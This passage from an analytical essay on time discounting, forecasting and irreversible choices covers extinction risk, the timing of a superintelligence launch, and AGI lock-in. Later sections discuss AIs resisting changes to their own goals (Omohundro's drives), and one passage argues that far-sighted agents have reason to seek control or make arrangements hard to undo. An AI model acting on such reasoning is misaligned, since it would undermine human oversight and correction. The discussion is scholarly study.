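| 50 centuries | 1.0 |

The danger has to end fairly soon, and the later risk has to be very low. If the risk fell only to 1% after the first century, the gain would be 20 centuries instead of 200.

Those who expect the risk of extinction to fall hope that a spacefaring civilization could survive the loss of a planet, and that better technology will protect it from pandemics and war. Tarsney finds this plausible but speculative, and cites Thorstad for the case against it. Settling space protects us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it may do little against engineered pathogens or artificial superintelligence, which many consider more dangerous. People a century ago could hardly have imagined most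 of the risks that worry us now, so new technology may keep creating dangers as fast as it removes them. However, if humanity does survive the next thousand years, that will be evidence that the threats were not extremely severe.

Thorstad's argument is also weaker if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If value grew as the cube of the number of centuries, as it might if settlement of space began immediately, removing this century's extinction risk would be worth 605 times the value of the first century, even if the risk were otherwise 20% in every century. A long wait before settlement would greatly reduce that figure, because humanity would probably die out first.

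Even with no growth, an agent needs to be very confident that the danger will persist before it can ignore the possibility that it ends. If the agent sees a 10% chance that a time of perils ends after this century, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk per century, removing this century's risk is worth about 21 centuries. If it sees only a 0.5% chance, removing the risk is still worth two.

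## Does better forecasting make an agent act more patiently?

Poor foresight can make an agent neglect the year 3000 even if it values future welfare as much as present welfare and expects humanity to survive. Better forecasts should then remove its apparent impatience, and we might expect advanced AI systems to act more patiently than people do.

### How noise imitates impatience

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model an agent with no time preference at all. Suppose it is considering a policy whose effect t years from now has a true value of u. It can't observe u, but it can imagine or simulate the outcome, which gives it a signal

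s = u + ε

where the error ε has a mean of zero and a variance of σ_t². The agent also has a prior: it believes that effects of this kind have a mean of μ and a variance of σ_u². If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule makes the best estimate an average of s and μ, with weights proportional to the inverse of each variance. The signal's share is

D(t) = (1/σ_t²) / (1/σ_t² + 1/σ_u²) = 1 / (1 + σ_t²/σ_u²)

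and the estimate is μ + D(t)(s − μ). Since the errors cancel on average, an agent with μ = 0 will on average value the effect at D(t)·u, which is what a discounter would do.

Gabaix and Laibson assume that distant events are harder to simulate. If the noise variance grows linearly, so that σ_t² = σ_ε²t, then

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

This is hyperbolic discounting, with α, the ratio of noise to prior variance, in place of k. An effect a century away gets a weight of 0.09 if α is 0.1 per year and 0.5 if α is 0.01. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting.

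They give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. She will lose 2 units if she swerves and 4 if she hits it. Most potholes are small, so her prior for the payoff from hitting one has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, while her view of this one has a noise variance of 9. On average she estimates the payoff at −1 + (1/10)(−4 + 1) = −1.3, which is better than the −2 from swerving. She drives on and loses 4, even though she made the best decision she could with what she saw.

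Noise pulls estimates towards the prior mean, μ, which needn't be zero. If μ = 1 and α = 0.1, a harm of −1 looks neutral ten years away and beneficial beyond that, while a benefit of 0.5 looks larger the further away it is. So an agent with an optimistic prior may overlook distant disasters, and a pessimistic one may seem to worry more about the far future than the present. Gabaix and Laibson think prior means are often close to zero, since good and bad events are both common.

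### Experience, intelligence and commitment

As-if discounting can produce the same reversals as actual discounting. In the earlier example, an agent with k = 0.1 per day planned to wait for 15 units on day 37 but took 10 on day 30. A patient agent with α = 0.1 would, on average, do the same, because by day 30 it could estimate the 10 accurately but would still be unsure of the 15.

Unlike the hyperbolic discounter, Gabaix and Laibson's agent never wants to restrict its later choices, because it expects to know more on day 30 than on day 0. They note that few products on the market, apart from ones like website blockers, serve only to restrict the buyer's later choices, and that in most experiments people will pay little or nothing for such restrictions.

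How people respond to experience should therefore help distinguish poor foresight from real impatience. Experience should make a poor forecaster act more patiently. It doesn't change a true time preference, though it may teach someone with inconsistent preferences to want a way to commit in advance. People who discount because they fear a debtor won't pay could become more or less patient, depending on how honest the debtor turns out to be.

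The model also predicts that intelligent agents will discount less, because they simulate the future with less noise. Gabaix and Laibson cite several studies in which people with higher IQ scores had lower measured discount rates, and others in which alcohol or a distracting mental task made people less patient. The correlations with IQ are weak evidence, because patient people may also study more and do better on tests. Experiments that give people information or time to think are more convincing. In one, researchers told older American workers about the benefits of claiming their state pension later, and early retirement fell by four percentage points within a year. In another, subjects given an hour to think before dividing up an unpleasant task over time chose more patiently than those who decided at once.

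### Patient monkeys

Some of the evidence that Gabaix and Laibson cite comes from animals. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task than in a Standard Intertemporal Choice Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) gave four rhesus monkeys two tasks on a screen. In the first, a monkey chose between a small drink soon and a larger one later, with delays of up to six seconds. The monkeys' choices fitted hyperbolic curves with a discount rate k between 0.38 and 0.77 per second, so a delay of one to three seconds halved a drink's value.

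The second task imitated foraging. A monkey could stay in a "patch", where each drink came after 0.6 seconds but was smaller than the last, or leave, wait between 4.8 and 12.8 seconds, and start again with a full-sized drink. The monkeys left close to the moment that maximized their intake per second, whereas an animal that discounted as steeply as the first task suggested would have stayed far too long. After Blanchard and Hayden removed outliers, three of the monkeys stayed a little too long and the fourth left on time. On days when a monkey was unusually impatient in the first task, it did not tend to stay too long in the second.

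Blanchard and Hayden suspect that the monkeys misunderstood the first task. Every trial took the same total time, so choosing the small drink didn't bring the next trial sooner. Similarly, in two experiments reported in *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015), people made better decisions when the options resembled foraging than when they came in the standard format.

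The results are good evidence that a steep measured discount rate needn't reflect a stable preference. They are less direct evidence that forecasting noise explains the steep rate. Three of the four monkeys had already trained extensively on the first task, which should have reduced any noise, yet they still looked impatient. A lasting misunderstanding seems to explain this better than random error.

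### How much further could an advanced AI see?

Gabaix and Laibson don't discuss AI, so applying their model to it is an inference. Suppose an AI's forecasts have a tenth of the noise variance of ours. This might not be hard to achieve, because averaging ten independent simulations divides the variance by ten. Let an agent's horizon be the delay at which D(t) falls to one half, which happens when the noise variance equals the prior variance. If the noise variance grows linearly with delay, the horizon is 1/α. The AI's α is a tenth of ours, so its horizon is ten times as long.

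In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors grow as e^(λt), their variance grows as e^(2λt). Starting from σ₀², it reaches the prior variance after

t = ln(σ_u²/σ₀²) / (2λ)

years. A tenfold cut in σ₀² adds only ln(10)/(2λ) years to this, however long the horizon was before. Suppose two forecasters both have a horizon of ten years, but one faces linear noise and the other faces errors that double every year:

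| Cut in noise variance | Horizon with linear noise | Horizon with chaotic noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 100 years | 11.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 10,000 years | 15 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 10 million years | 20 years |

More computing may not even add those extra years. If every simulation starts from the same faulty measurement of today's conditions, averaging them won't remove the error.

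The two kinds of noise also affect the weight on years beyond the horizon differently. Gabaix and Laibson show that as-if discounting is exactly exponential only if the noise variance grows exponentially, an assumption they call "heroic" but which chaos nearly satisfies. In the chaotic column, the weight eventually falls by a factor of four each year, which would outweigh growth in the value at stake even if a spacefaring civilization made that value grow as t³. With linear noise, the weight falls only as 1/t, so under the same growth later years would still matter more than earlier ones.

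An advanced AI would probably find some distant consequences much easier to predict than others. It might be able to predict average rainfall over the next century, even though it couldn't predict individual storms that far ahead. So better forecasting could make it act patiently about some consequences and leave it almost as short-sighted as we are about others.

Gabaix and Laibson's second version of the model suggests that complexity also limits patience. Suppose the value of an event t years ahead is the sum of N components, and the agent has time to work out only n of them. The agent then gives the event a weight of D(t) = n/N. If tracing n components t years ahead takes n × t steps and the agent can manage C steps, the weight is C/(Nt), capped at 1. An agent with ten times the capacity can give the same weight to events ten times as far away, unless the world has also become ten times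 as complicated. An AI living among many other AIs that invent things and react to each other might therefore gain very little from extra capacity.

Better forecasting also can't remove pure time preference. An agent with a pure time preference of ρ weights a benefit forecast t years ahead by e^(−ρt)·D(t), and better forecasting raises only D(t). At ρ = 1% per year, an agent that could predict the year 3000 perfectly would still give benefits in that year almost no weight.

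### Controlling an outcome instead of predicting it

A homeowner can predict that her living room will be at 20°C next January without predicting January's weather, because her thermostat will measure and correct the temperature every few minutes.

The same applies to a chaotic system. If errors double every year, an uncorrected error of one unit becomes about 10³⁰¹ units after a thousand years. An agent that brings the error back to one unit every year keeps it from ever exceeding two, and needs to forecast only as far as its next correction. The agent can then give the thousandth year a weight close to 1, provided that it or a successor will still be there with the same aim and enough power to make the corrections.

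Under those conditions, the agent must predict its own survival and goals instead of the weather, and it may have rivals trying to steer the same outcome in a different direction. The result of that struggle may be easier to predict than the path of a storm, but that depends on the rivals.

So an agent that cares about the far future and forecasts badly has a reason to seek control, or to make its preferred arrangements hard to undo. An agent that looks impatient because its forecasts are poor could start making thousand-year plans if it gained enough power, even if its forecasts got no better. (Leaving mistakes for later agents to correct is a different strategy, since the later agents then decide what counts as a mistake.)

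### Discoveries nobody can foresee

Some philosophers think the far future is unpredictable in principle. In *against longtermism* (2020), the blogger Vaden Masrani makes this case against strong longtermism, the view that an action's effects over the next hundred or even thousand years are little more than tie-breakers compared with its later effects. Masrani argues that the course of human history depends on future discoveries, and that we can't know today what we will only learn tomorrow. Someone in the year 1200 could not have assigned any probability to the invention of the internet in the 1990s, because they could not have conceived of it.

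The argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, as Masrani explains in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict the growth of scientific knowledge, so no such method can predict the course of history. Popper acknowledged that this rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it, and that we can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions.

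In reply, MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, pointed out that we can often predict things better than chance without fully understanding them. For example, we can guess what a friend will do without knowing everything the friend knows. The person in 1200, though unable to imagine the internet, could have predicted that people in the 1990s would still fall ill and want to talk to relatives far away.

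Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that climate scientists make useful forecasts for 2100, and that forecasting the dangers of AI is harder only in degree. Masrani answers that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which always hold, while forecasts about AI rest on trends, which stop. A child who grows one foot in her first year and two in her second won't be fifty feet tall at fifty. This warning about extrapolation is fair, but temperatures in 2100 also depend on how much carbon people emit, which depends in turn on future inventions. Climate scientists deal with this by making conditional forecasts, and people who study extinction can do the same. For example, they can forecast that if a pathogen kills everyone, there will be no humans in the year 3000, whatever we might otherwise have discovered.

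Masrani also claims that the expected size of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. In one, someone shouts "1", in another, "2", and so on. The proportion of black balls in an infinite collection of black and white balls can likewise seem to be half or two thirds, depending on how we order them. In *A response to the EA forum*, he reports that the most common objection was that this argument proves too much. It does seem to, since someone might also shout any number next Tuesday, and we can still make plans for Wednesday. We can give a probability to humanity's survival without counting futures one by one.

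Popper's argument is easier to assess in Gabaix and Laibson's terms. They mention, but set aside, the possibility that no amount of effort would reveal some parts of the future. If 90% of what determines an action's value in the year 3000 depends on undiscovered knowledge, the weight D can't exceed 0.1. That is a serious limit, but an agent with α = 0.1 gives the same weight to effects 90 years away. For Masrani to show that we should ignore the year 3000 altogether, the unknowable share would have to be almost 100%.

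An AI might foresee human discoveries because it had already made them, but greater intelligence wouldn't let it foresee its own. If AIs made most of the discoveries that shape history, they might find their future as hard to predict as we find ours.

### Can a weak forecast do harm?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks we should ignore effects a billion or more years away, even if we can predict them slightly better than chance. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2025), he argues that we can't be justified in thinking that even human extinction would have more bad consequences than good ones that far ahead. If we could make such a guess, he says, the odds of a good result would still be negligible because probabilities compound over time.

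When Schwitzgebel presented these ideas to longtermist philosophers in Oxford, several replied that one can make a humble estimate, discount it heavily for overconfidence, and then act on whatever is left. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), he answers that it is better not to make the estimate, partly because of the effort. By one of his calculations, the expected benefit of such reasoning is a quadrillionth of a life, which may not justify a millisecond of thought. He also worries that people will use such reasoning to rationalize what they already wanted to do.

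His other main reason is that far-future reasoning adds noise to decisions. Suppose you have weighed up two options on ordinary evidence and then consult a horoscope. It can change your decision only by leading you away from your best estimate. Now suppose the horoscope has a tiny amount of predictive value, and its prediction is that one option will save trillions of lives. The right response is to cut that number by 24 orders of magnitude, to about a trillionth of a life. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone who had bothered to read the horoscope could give it so little weight.

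An ideal Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem, since it gives each signal exactly the weight D and a worthless one gets zero. But suppose an agent with a prior mean of zero gives the signal some other weight, w. Its average squared error is then

(1 − w)²σ_u² + w²σ_t²

If the agent ignores the signal, its squared error is σ_u². Using the signal reduces that error only if w is less than 2D. When D is 0.5, the agent can take the signal at face value (w = 1) and do no worse than if it had ignored it. When D is 0.09, any weight above 0.18 does harm. When D is 10⁻²⁴, the agent must choose a weight below 2 × 10⁻²⁴ to benefit at all, and even the best choice reduces the squared error by only one part in 10²⁴.

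Schwitzgebel's advice therefore looks sound for people guessing about the next billion years. It is much weaker over a few centuries, where a rough forecast can help even a clumsy reasoner. His own example of good practice is someone who considers only the next thousand years, and Tarsney's more favourable calculations also rely on thousands or millions of years rather than billions. An AI that accurately judged how unreliable its forecasts were could safely use weaker signals than we can, though it would still have to decide whether they were worth the computing time.

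### A yearly discount for ignorance

An agent might try to account for its ignorance of the future by discounting at a fixed rate, say 1% a year. Participants in an online forum argued about this while discussing whether to delay advanced AI. One defended high discount rates because the future gets harder to predict the further we look, without appealing to pure time preference.

Another replied that a 1% rate gives absurd results over long periods. He was fairly confident that he could make at least a one-in-ten-billion difference to the probability that the equivalent of 10³⁰ people would be tortured in a million years' time. Without discounting, that is 10²⁰ people in expectation. An agent discounting at 1% a year would ignore it, because an event a million years away would have a weight of about 10⁻⁴³⁴³. He thought ignorance might reduce the weight of the very long run to 10% or 1% in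 total, but wouldn't keep reducing it every year.

The disagreement was largely about lock-in, a state in which values or institutions persist for a very long time and are very hard to change. If lock-in is coming, the world may be hard to predict until it happens and easy to predict afterwards. An agent might then discount at 1% a year for 300 years and not at all after that, so every later date would have a weight of 5%. The defender of discounting found lock-in speculative and thought the world must be harder to predict a billion years ahead than a thousand.

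He may be right about that, but it doesn't justify a constant rate. If an agent sees only a one in ten chance of lock-in after 300 years, and otherwise discounts at 1% a year forever, the year one million still has a weight of 0.5%. The average behaves as it did with an unknown extinction hazard, because the most predictable scenario dominates at long delays. Similarly, in Gabaix and Laibson's model, if forecasting noise is the same at every future date, the agent gives full weight to the present and one lower weight to all later dates.

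The two participants nearly agreed on a compromise in which the discount rate depends on how much the world is changing. The rate would rise as advanced AI approached and fall once technological progress slowed. An agent that discounted this way might find the 2040s very hard to plan for, but care nearly as much about its effect on the year 1,000,000 as on the year 3000.

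## Which mistakes can be left for later correction?

An agent that can't foresee the year 3000 may not need to. If a law passed today turns out badly, people in 2100 or 2500 can repeal it, and they will know more than we do. Someone can leave a problem to them without caring about them any less. But this works only if they notice the mistake and can undo it.

### Why patient agents experiment more

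Suppose an agent has a safe option that pays 0.5 in every period. It could instead try a new option, which has a probability p of paying 1 in every period and otherwise pays nothing. One trial reveals which. If γ is the discount factor, the safe option is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), and trying the new one is worth

p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) · 0.5γ/(1 − γ)

because after a failed trial the agent goes back to the safe option. The trial is worthwhile if

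p ≥ 0.5(1 − γ) / (1 − 0.5γ)

An agent with γ = 0.5 needs a 33% chance of success to justify a trial, compared with 9% for γ = 0.9 and 1% for γ = 0.99. All three agents lose the same 0.5 if a trial fails, but a more patient agent gives more weight to the later periods in which a success would continue to bring benefits.

One trial rarely shows whether the new option is good. Suppose that a good option pays 1 unit in 80% of periods and nothing in the rest, and that a bad one never pays. The agent starts by giving the new option a 50% chance of being good. A payment would prove that it is good, but a failure might be bad luck. With γ = 0.9, another trial is worthwhile only if the chance that the option is good is at least 16.9%. By Bayes' rule, a single failure cuts that chance from 50% to 16.7%, so the agent gives up. It will never find out if it was wrong, because the safe option provides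 no evidence about the new one. If the new option is good, an agent with γ = 0.9 abandons it 20% of the time. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives up only after three failures in a row, which happens with a good option 0.8% of the time.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, found the same problem in shop pricing. A shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price learns only from sales at the price it charges. Even if it follows the best policy for its discount rate, it may settle permanently on the less profitable price. It could still correct the mistake, but it judges that another experiment isn't worth the cost.

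Learning is harder still when the people who supply the evidence have a stake in the result. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* considers customers who may reject a price to influence what the seller charges later. The seller then often does best by setting prices from which it learns nothing.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Trial and error works badly if nobody can undo the first trial. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for the development of wild land. A town can leave a valley wild and still flood it for a dam later, but once it floods the valley, it can't get the old one back.

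Suppose the dam will bring a gain of 10 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 10 otherwise, and the town will learn which after one period. Building now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the town waits, it will build only if the news is good, which is worth 6γ today. Waiting is therefore better if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 5.94, so a town that builds at once gives up 3.94, which is the option value of keeping the choice open.

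The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term "quasi-option value" and explains that it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If no news were coming, waiting would be worth only 2γ and the town should build today. If the town could remove a bad dam after one period and avoid the loss for free, building today would be worth 6, and the town would again have no reason to wait. If removing a bad dam cost c (in today's terms), building today would be worth 6 − 0.4c, so waiting would be better if c were more than 15(1 − γ). This threshold is 1.5 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.15 at γ = 0.99. A very patient town will wait to avoid even minor permanent damage because it loses so little by delaying.

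An observer who didn't know the town was expecting news would see it turn down an expected gain of 2 today for the same expected gain later, and might conclude that it had a negative discount rate. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) similarly argues that when it is uncertain what later people will want, the value of keeping their options open is, under certain conditions, equivalent to a lower discount rate on future benefits.

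Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the news arrives whether or not anyone builds. If the town can learn only by building, it may do best to start small. Suppose a dam a tenth of the size brings a tenth of the gain or loss and shows whether the rest would bring a gain or a loss. Building it first is worth 0.2 + 5.4γ, or about 5.5 at γ = 0.99. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) shows that some of the standard conclusions need to change when partial development is possible.

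### How long a mistake lasts

Suppose a mistake does the same harm every year until someone corrects it, and the chance of correction is c per year. As with Tarsney's nullifying events, the chance that the mistake remains uncorrected after t years is e^(−ct), so the expected total is 1/c years' worth of harm. If c is 5%, the total is 20 years' worth, almost all of it within the first few centuries. A government choosing between two tax codes can therefore ignore their effects on the year 3000, even if it gives full weight to the welfare of the people who will live then. If nobody can ever correct the mistake, c is zero, and the harm in the year 3000 counts in full.

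So an agent that doesn't discount distant effects may neglect only the reversible ones, and it has to be very sure which those are. Suppose there is a 99% chance that c is 5% and a 1% chance that the mistake is permanent. If civilization lasts a million years, the permanent case adds 10,000 years' worth of expected harm and the correctable case only about 20.

### Does moral progress need feedback?

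Later people can't correct a moral mistake unless they recognize it as one. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Ben Chugg argues that longtermism would make them less likely to do so, though he doesn't object to a zero rate of pure time preference. In his view, we improve our morals much as we improve our technology, by solving a problem, seeing what goes wrong and criticizing the result. Painkillers, for example, relieved suffering and then led to an opioid epidemic. New moral problems are as hard to foresee as new discoveries, and nobody a thousand years ago could have predicted factory farming. If we disregard what our actions do in the next hundred or thousand years, he argues, we lose the only feedback we will ever get.

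Longtermists can reply that they have good reason to solve present problems, since a society that does so will be better placed to deal with later ones. Chugg anticipates this reply. He says that attention is limited, so time spent guessing about distant problems is taken from present ones, and that the label "longtermist" would mean nothing if longtermists worked only on present problems. But longtermism could still affect which present problems they chose. Someone worried about the year 3000 might put preventing a deadly pandemic ahead of treating a painful disease that kills few people.

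Some readers also disputed the claim that long-range forecasts get no feedback. One commenter suggested checking how accurate people had been on other questions, but conceded that this tells us little about probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁹. Another argued that putting numbers on a forecast can make it easier to criticize. Chugg replied that probabilities for unknowable events give a false sense of security.

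The objection about very small probabilities has some merit. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* accepts that future people matter, but notes that if the future holds 10²⁴ lives, spending $100 to cut existential risk by 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ does as much good as giving it to the best global health charities. Nobody could check whether the money had that effect. The essay compares donors who fund such tiny reductions to investors who try to beat the market, when most would do better to hold a bit of everything. It still supports efforts to reduce existential risk that have good evidence behind them.

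Chugg's argument is strong for policies we can revise, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. He would continue to reduce the threat of nuclear war and pandemics because of the danger they pose now. He also concludes that the best we can do for the future is to protect our ability to make progress and correct mistakes. A longtermist could agree and add that this ability matters more the longer it lasts.

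### When should humanity launch superintelligence?

Launching an AI far more capable than any human could be an irreversible mistake, so Arrow and Fisher's argument seems to favor waiting to make it safer. But waiting also brings irreversible losses, because about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may want to wait for a better surgeon but could die in the meantime.

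Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would bring medicine that raises this to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

People can also choose when to launch. Let m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and suppose that safety work reduces this risk at a continuous rate of r per year. With a pure time preference of ρ, the best delay is

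t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. Suppose p₀ is 50% and nobody discounts. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it cuts the risk by 50% a year, the best delay is only 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If it cuts the risk by 1% a year, people should launch at once, because waiting would cost more years of life than it saved.

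One might expect impatience to favour an early launch, but in this model it does the opposite. Discounting shrinks the value of the centuries that people stand to gain, while the next few decades, which a failed launch would take from them, keep most of their weight. The effect reverses if a launch would also make life much better, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formulas give these delays:

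| Quality of life after a successful launch | No discounting | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

Without discounting, the quality of life hardly affects the delay, because 1,400 years already count for so much more than 40.

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but a rough calculation shows how much they could matter. Suppose nearly all value lies in the future after a successful launch, and the only danger in waiting is a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. With the same initial risk and safety progress, the best delay is 38 years with no discounting and 7.5 years at ρ = 3%, so under these assumptions a lower discount rate favors waiting longer.

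Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. He also considers safety tests in which a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance. Such tests are useful only if those in charge act on the results.

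A pause could also become a permanent mistake. Bostrom describes a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but balks at the edge. Hyperbolic discounters might treat a launch date the same way, deciding "not today" each time it arrived. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried if a single international body controls the timing. Because a pause could backfire in many other ways, such as driving the work into secret military projects, he doesn't think his models support any particular policy by themselves.

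### Could a mistake become permanent?

Later people might be unable to correct a mistake even if humanity survives. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would make this kind of lock-in possible. They define lock-in as a sharp narrowing of the ways some feature of the future could plausibly turn out. Their definition covers both a dictatorship that suppresses all dissent and a thoughtful society that is open to changing its mind but very unlikely to do so.

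Past regimes drifted from their founders' aims partly because the founders died and left few records. We can't ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. But an AI could hold a detailed set of values and apply it to new cases, and engineers could protect those values with digital error correction. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the chance that most of them flip is 0.03%. With 21 copies, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so after a billion yearly checks the chance that the bit has changed is about three in a hundred million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

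In digital error correction, an "error" is any departure from the stored original. If the founders were wrong about, say, whether animals matter, their mistake is part of the original and the system will preserve it.

The AIs might still drift away from the stored values as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could start a fresh copy of an AI with the original values to judge hard cases, or consult many copies with different experiences and take a majority vote. In the extreme, it could ban any reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. They are less confident in these methods than in storage. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

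These claims are about feasibility and depend on an institution with uncontested military and economic power, at least for a time. People who don't discount the future could have a strong motive to build such an institution, because stability would let them determine how civilization uses most of the resources in space.

### Can markets and democracy keep correcting mistakes?

No institution has ever had that much power, and Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that liberal democracies exist partly to prevent it. Elections, separated powers and individual rights stop any one group from taking over permanently. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for AGI that emerges in a liberal democracy to lead to a dominant institution, because many groups would have to agree to give up their chance of winning later.

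Democracy also lets people correct mistakes they couldn't have foreseen. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this ability will matter more in the far future, when policies will have less predictable effects and a dictator might live for centuries. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism but didn't foresee that markets and welfare states would make workers far richer.

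One weakness of markets is that today's buyers and sellers usually don't care about people in the distant future. Goldstein and Salib hope that longer lives will help, since someone who expects to be alive in a thousand years has a selfish reason to look after the world. They admit that such a person may invest mainly in things that only she will enjoy, though new technology would also benefit people not yet born.

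Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a lock-in of values would be so bad, because markets can serve people well even if they never become wiser or kinder. This reply is less convincing, because they measure welfare by how well people get what they want, and they concede that lock-in might be more worrying on other theories of welfare. If consumers' views about animals never changed, an efficient market could go on supplying factory-farmed meat forever.

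The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what it values before doing anything irreversible. This resembles Arrow and Fisher's advice to wait for news before flooding the valley. But Goldstein and Salib point out that even at 3% annual growth, the economy would be more than 350 times larger after 200 years. To keep the world from changing while people reflected, someone would have to block that growth, perhaps by banning AI development or the settlement of space.

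Elections also can't correct a mistake that ends elections. Finnveden and colleagues note that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will eventually do so. If that chance were 0.1% a year, a democracy would have less than a 0.01% chance of lasting ten thousand years. To improve its odds, it might have to make some things permanent. They suggest an institution that resists all change except change made in ways people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

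Its founders would still have to decide who can vote. Goldstein and Salib warn that AIs are cheap to copy, so if each one had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could decide an election. They suggest that the law could cap AIs' share of the vote, or deny the vote to AIs that only follow their owners' orders. But if AIs turned out to deserve an equal say, a permanent cap would be unjust, and later elections could not correct it.

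## Would self-modification and competition make advanced agents patient?

An agent's patience matters a good deal if it can make mistakes that nobody will ever correct. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This gives us reason not to assume that a superintelligent AI would be patient, even though we associate foresight with wisdom.

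He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Whether or not this indifference is irrational, the man could be brilliant at rearranging his life so that his pains fall on Tuesdays. Likewise, an AI could be an excellent forecaster and still have a high rate of pure time preference.

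Such an AI might still spread through space. Bostrom points out that discounting shrinks the cost of a future space probe along with its benefits. Suppose a probe's benefits arrive a century after launch. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the probe is worth launching if it returns more than 2.7 times its cost, whether the launch is today or in a hundred million years. At 5%, it would have to return more than 148 times its cost. Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate could stop a superintelligence from developing some technologies at all.

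The orthogonality thesis shows only that an impatient superintelligence is possible. It might still be rare if AIs tend to edit impatience out of themselves or if patient AIs outgrow impatient ones.

### Would an AI rewrite its own discount rate?

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including a tendency to preserve their utility functions, which represent what they want. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript posted in 2009, he gives the example of an agent that loves books and would resist being altered to want to burn them, because it judges the change by its current goals.

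The same reasoning applies to a discount rate. Suppose an AI investor's welfare is the logarithm of its consumption, it earns a return r, and it has a pure time preference of ρ. If it consumes a share c of its wealth W each year, its wealth grows at r − c and its total discounted welfare is

ln(cW)/ρ + (r − c)/ρ²

This is largest when c = ρ, so an investor with ρ = 3% consumes 3% of its wealth a year. If it lowered its discount rate to 1%, it would start consuming 1%. At a return of 5%, its present self would consider the change as bad as losing 35% of its consumption in every future year, so it would leave its discount rate alone. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a proof along these lines for agents with a constant discount factor.

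There are exceptions. Omohundro mentions an agent that changes its goals to make a threat or promise credible, and Bostrom notes that an agent might miss out on good deals if potential partners can't trust it. To win a partner for a long project, an impatient AI could therefore make itself patient and let others verify the change.

The argument also assumes a particular kind of agent. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the agent must evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function, be able to predict how a modification would affect its behaviour, and have a utility function that doesn't favour the modification. To see why the first condition matters, suppose an AI scored each modification by the utility function it would have afterwards. One unit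 of welfare a year forever is worth 33 units at a discount rate of 3% and 1,000 at 0.1%, so this AI would make itself more patient just to raise its score. If it expected a life of suffering, it would make itself less patient for the same reason.

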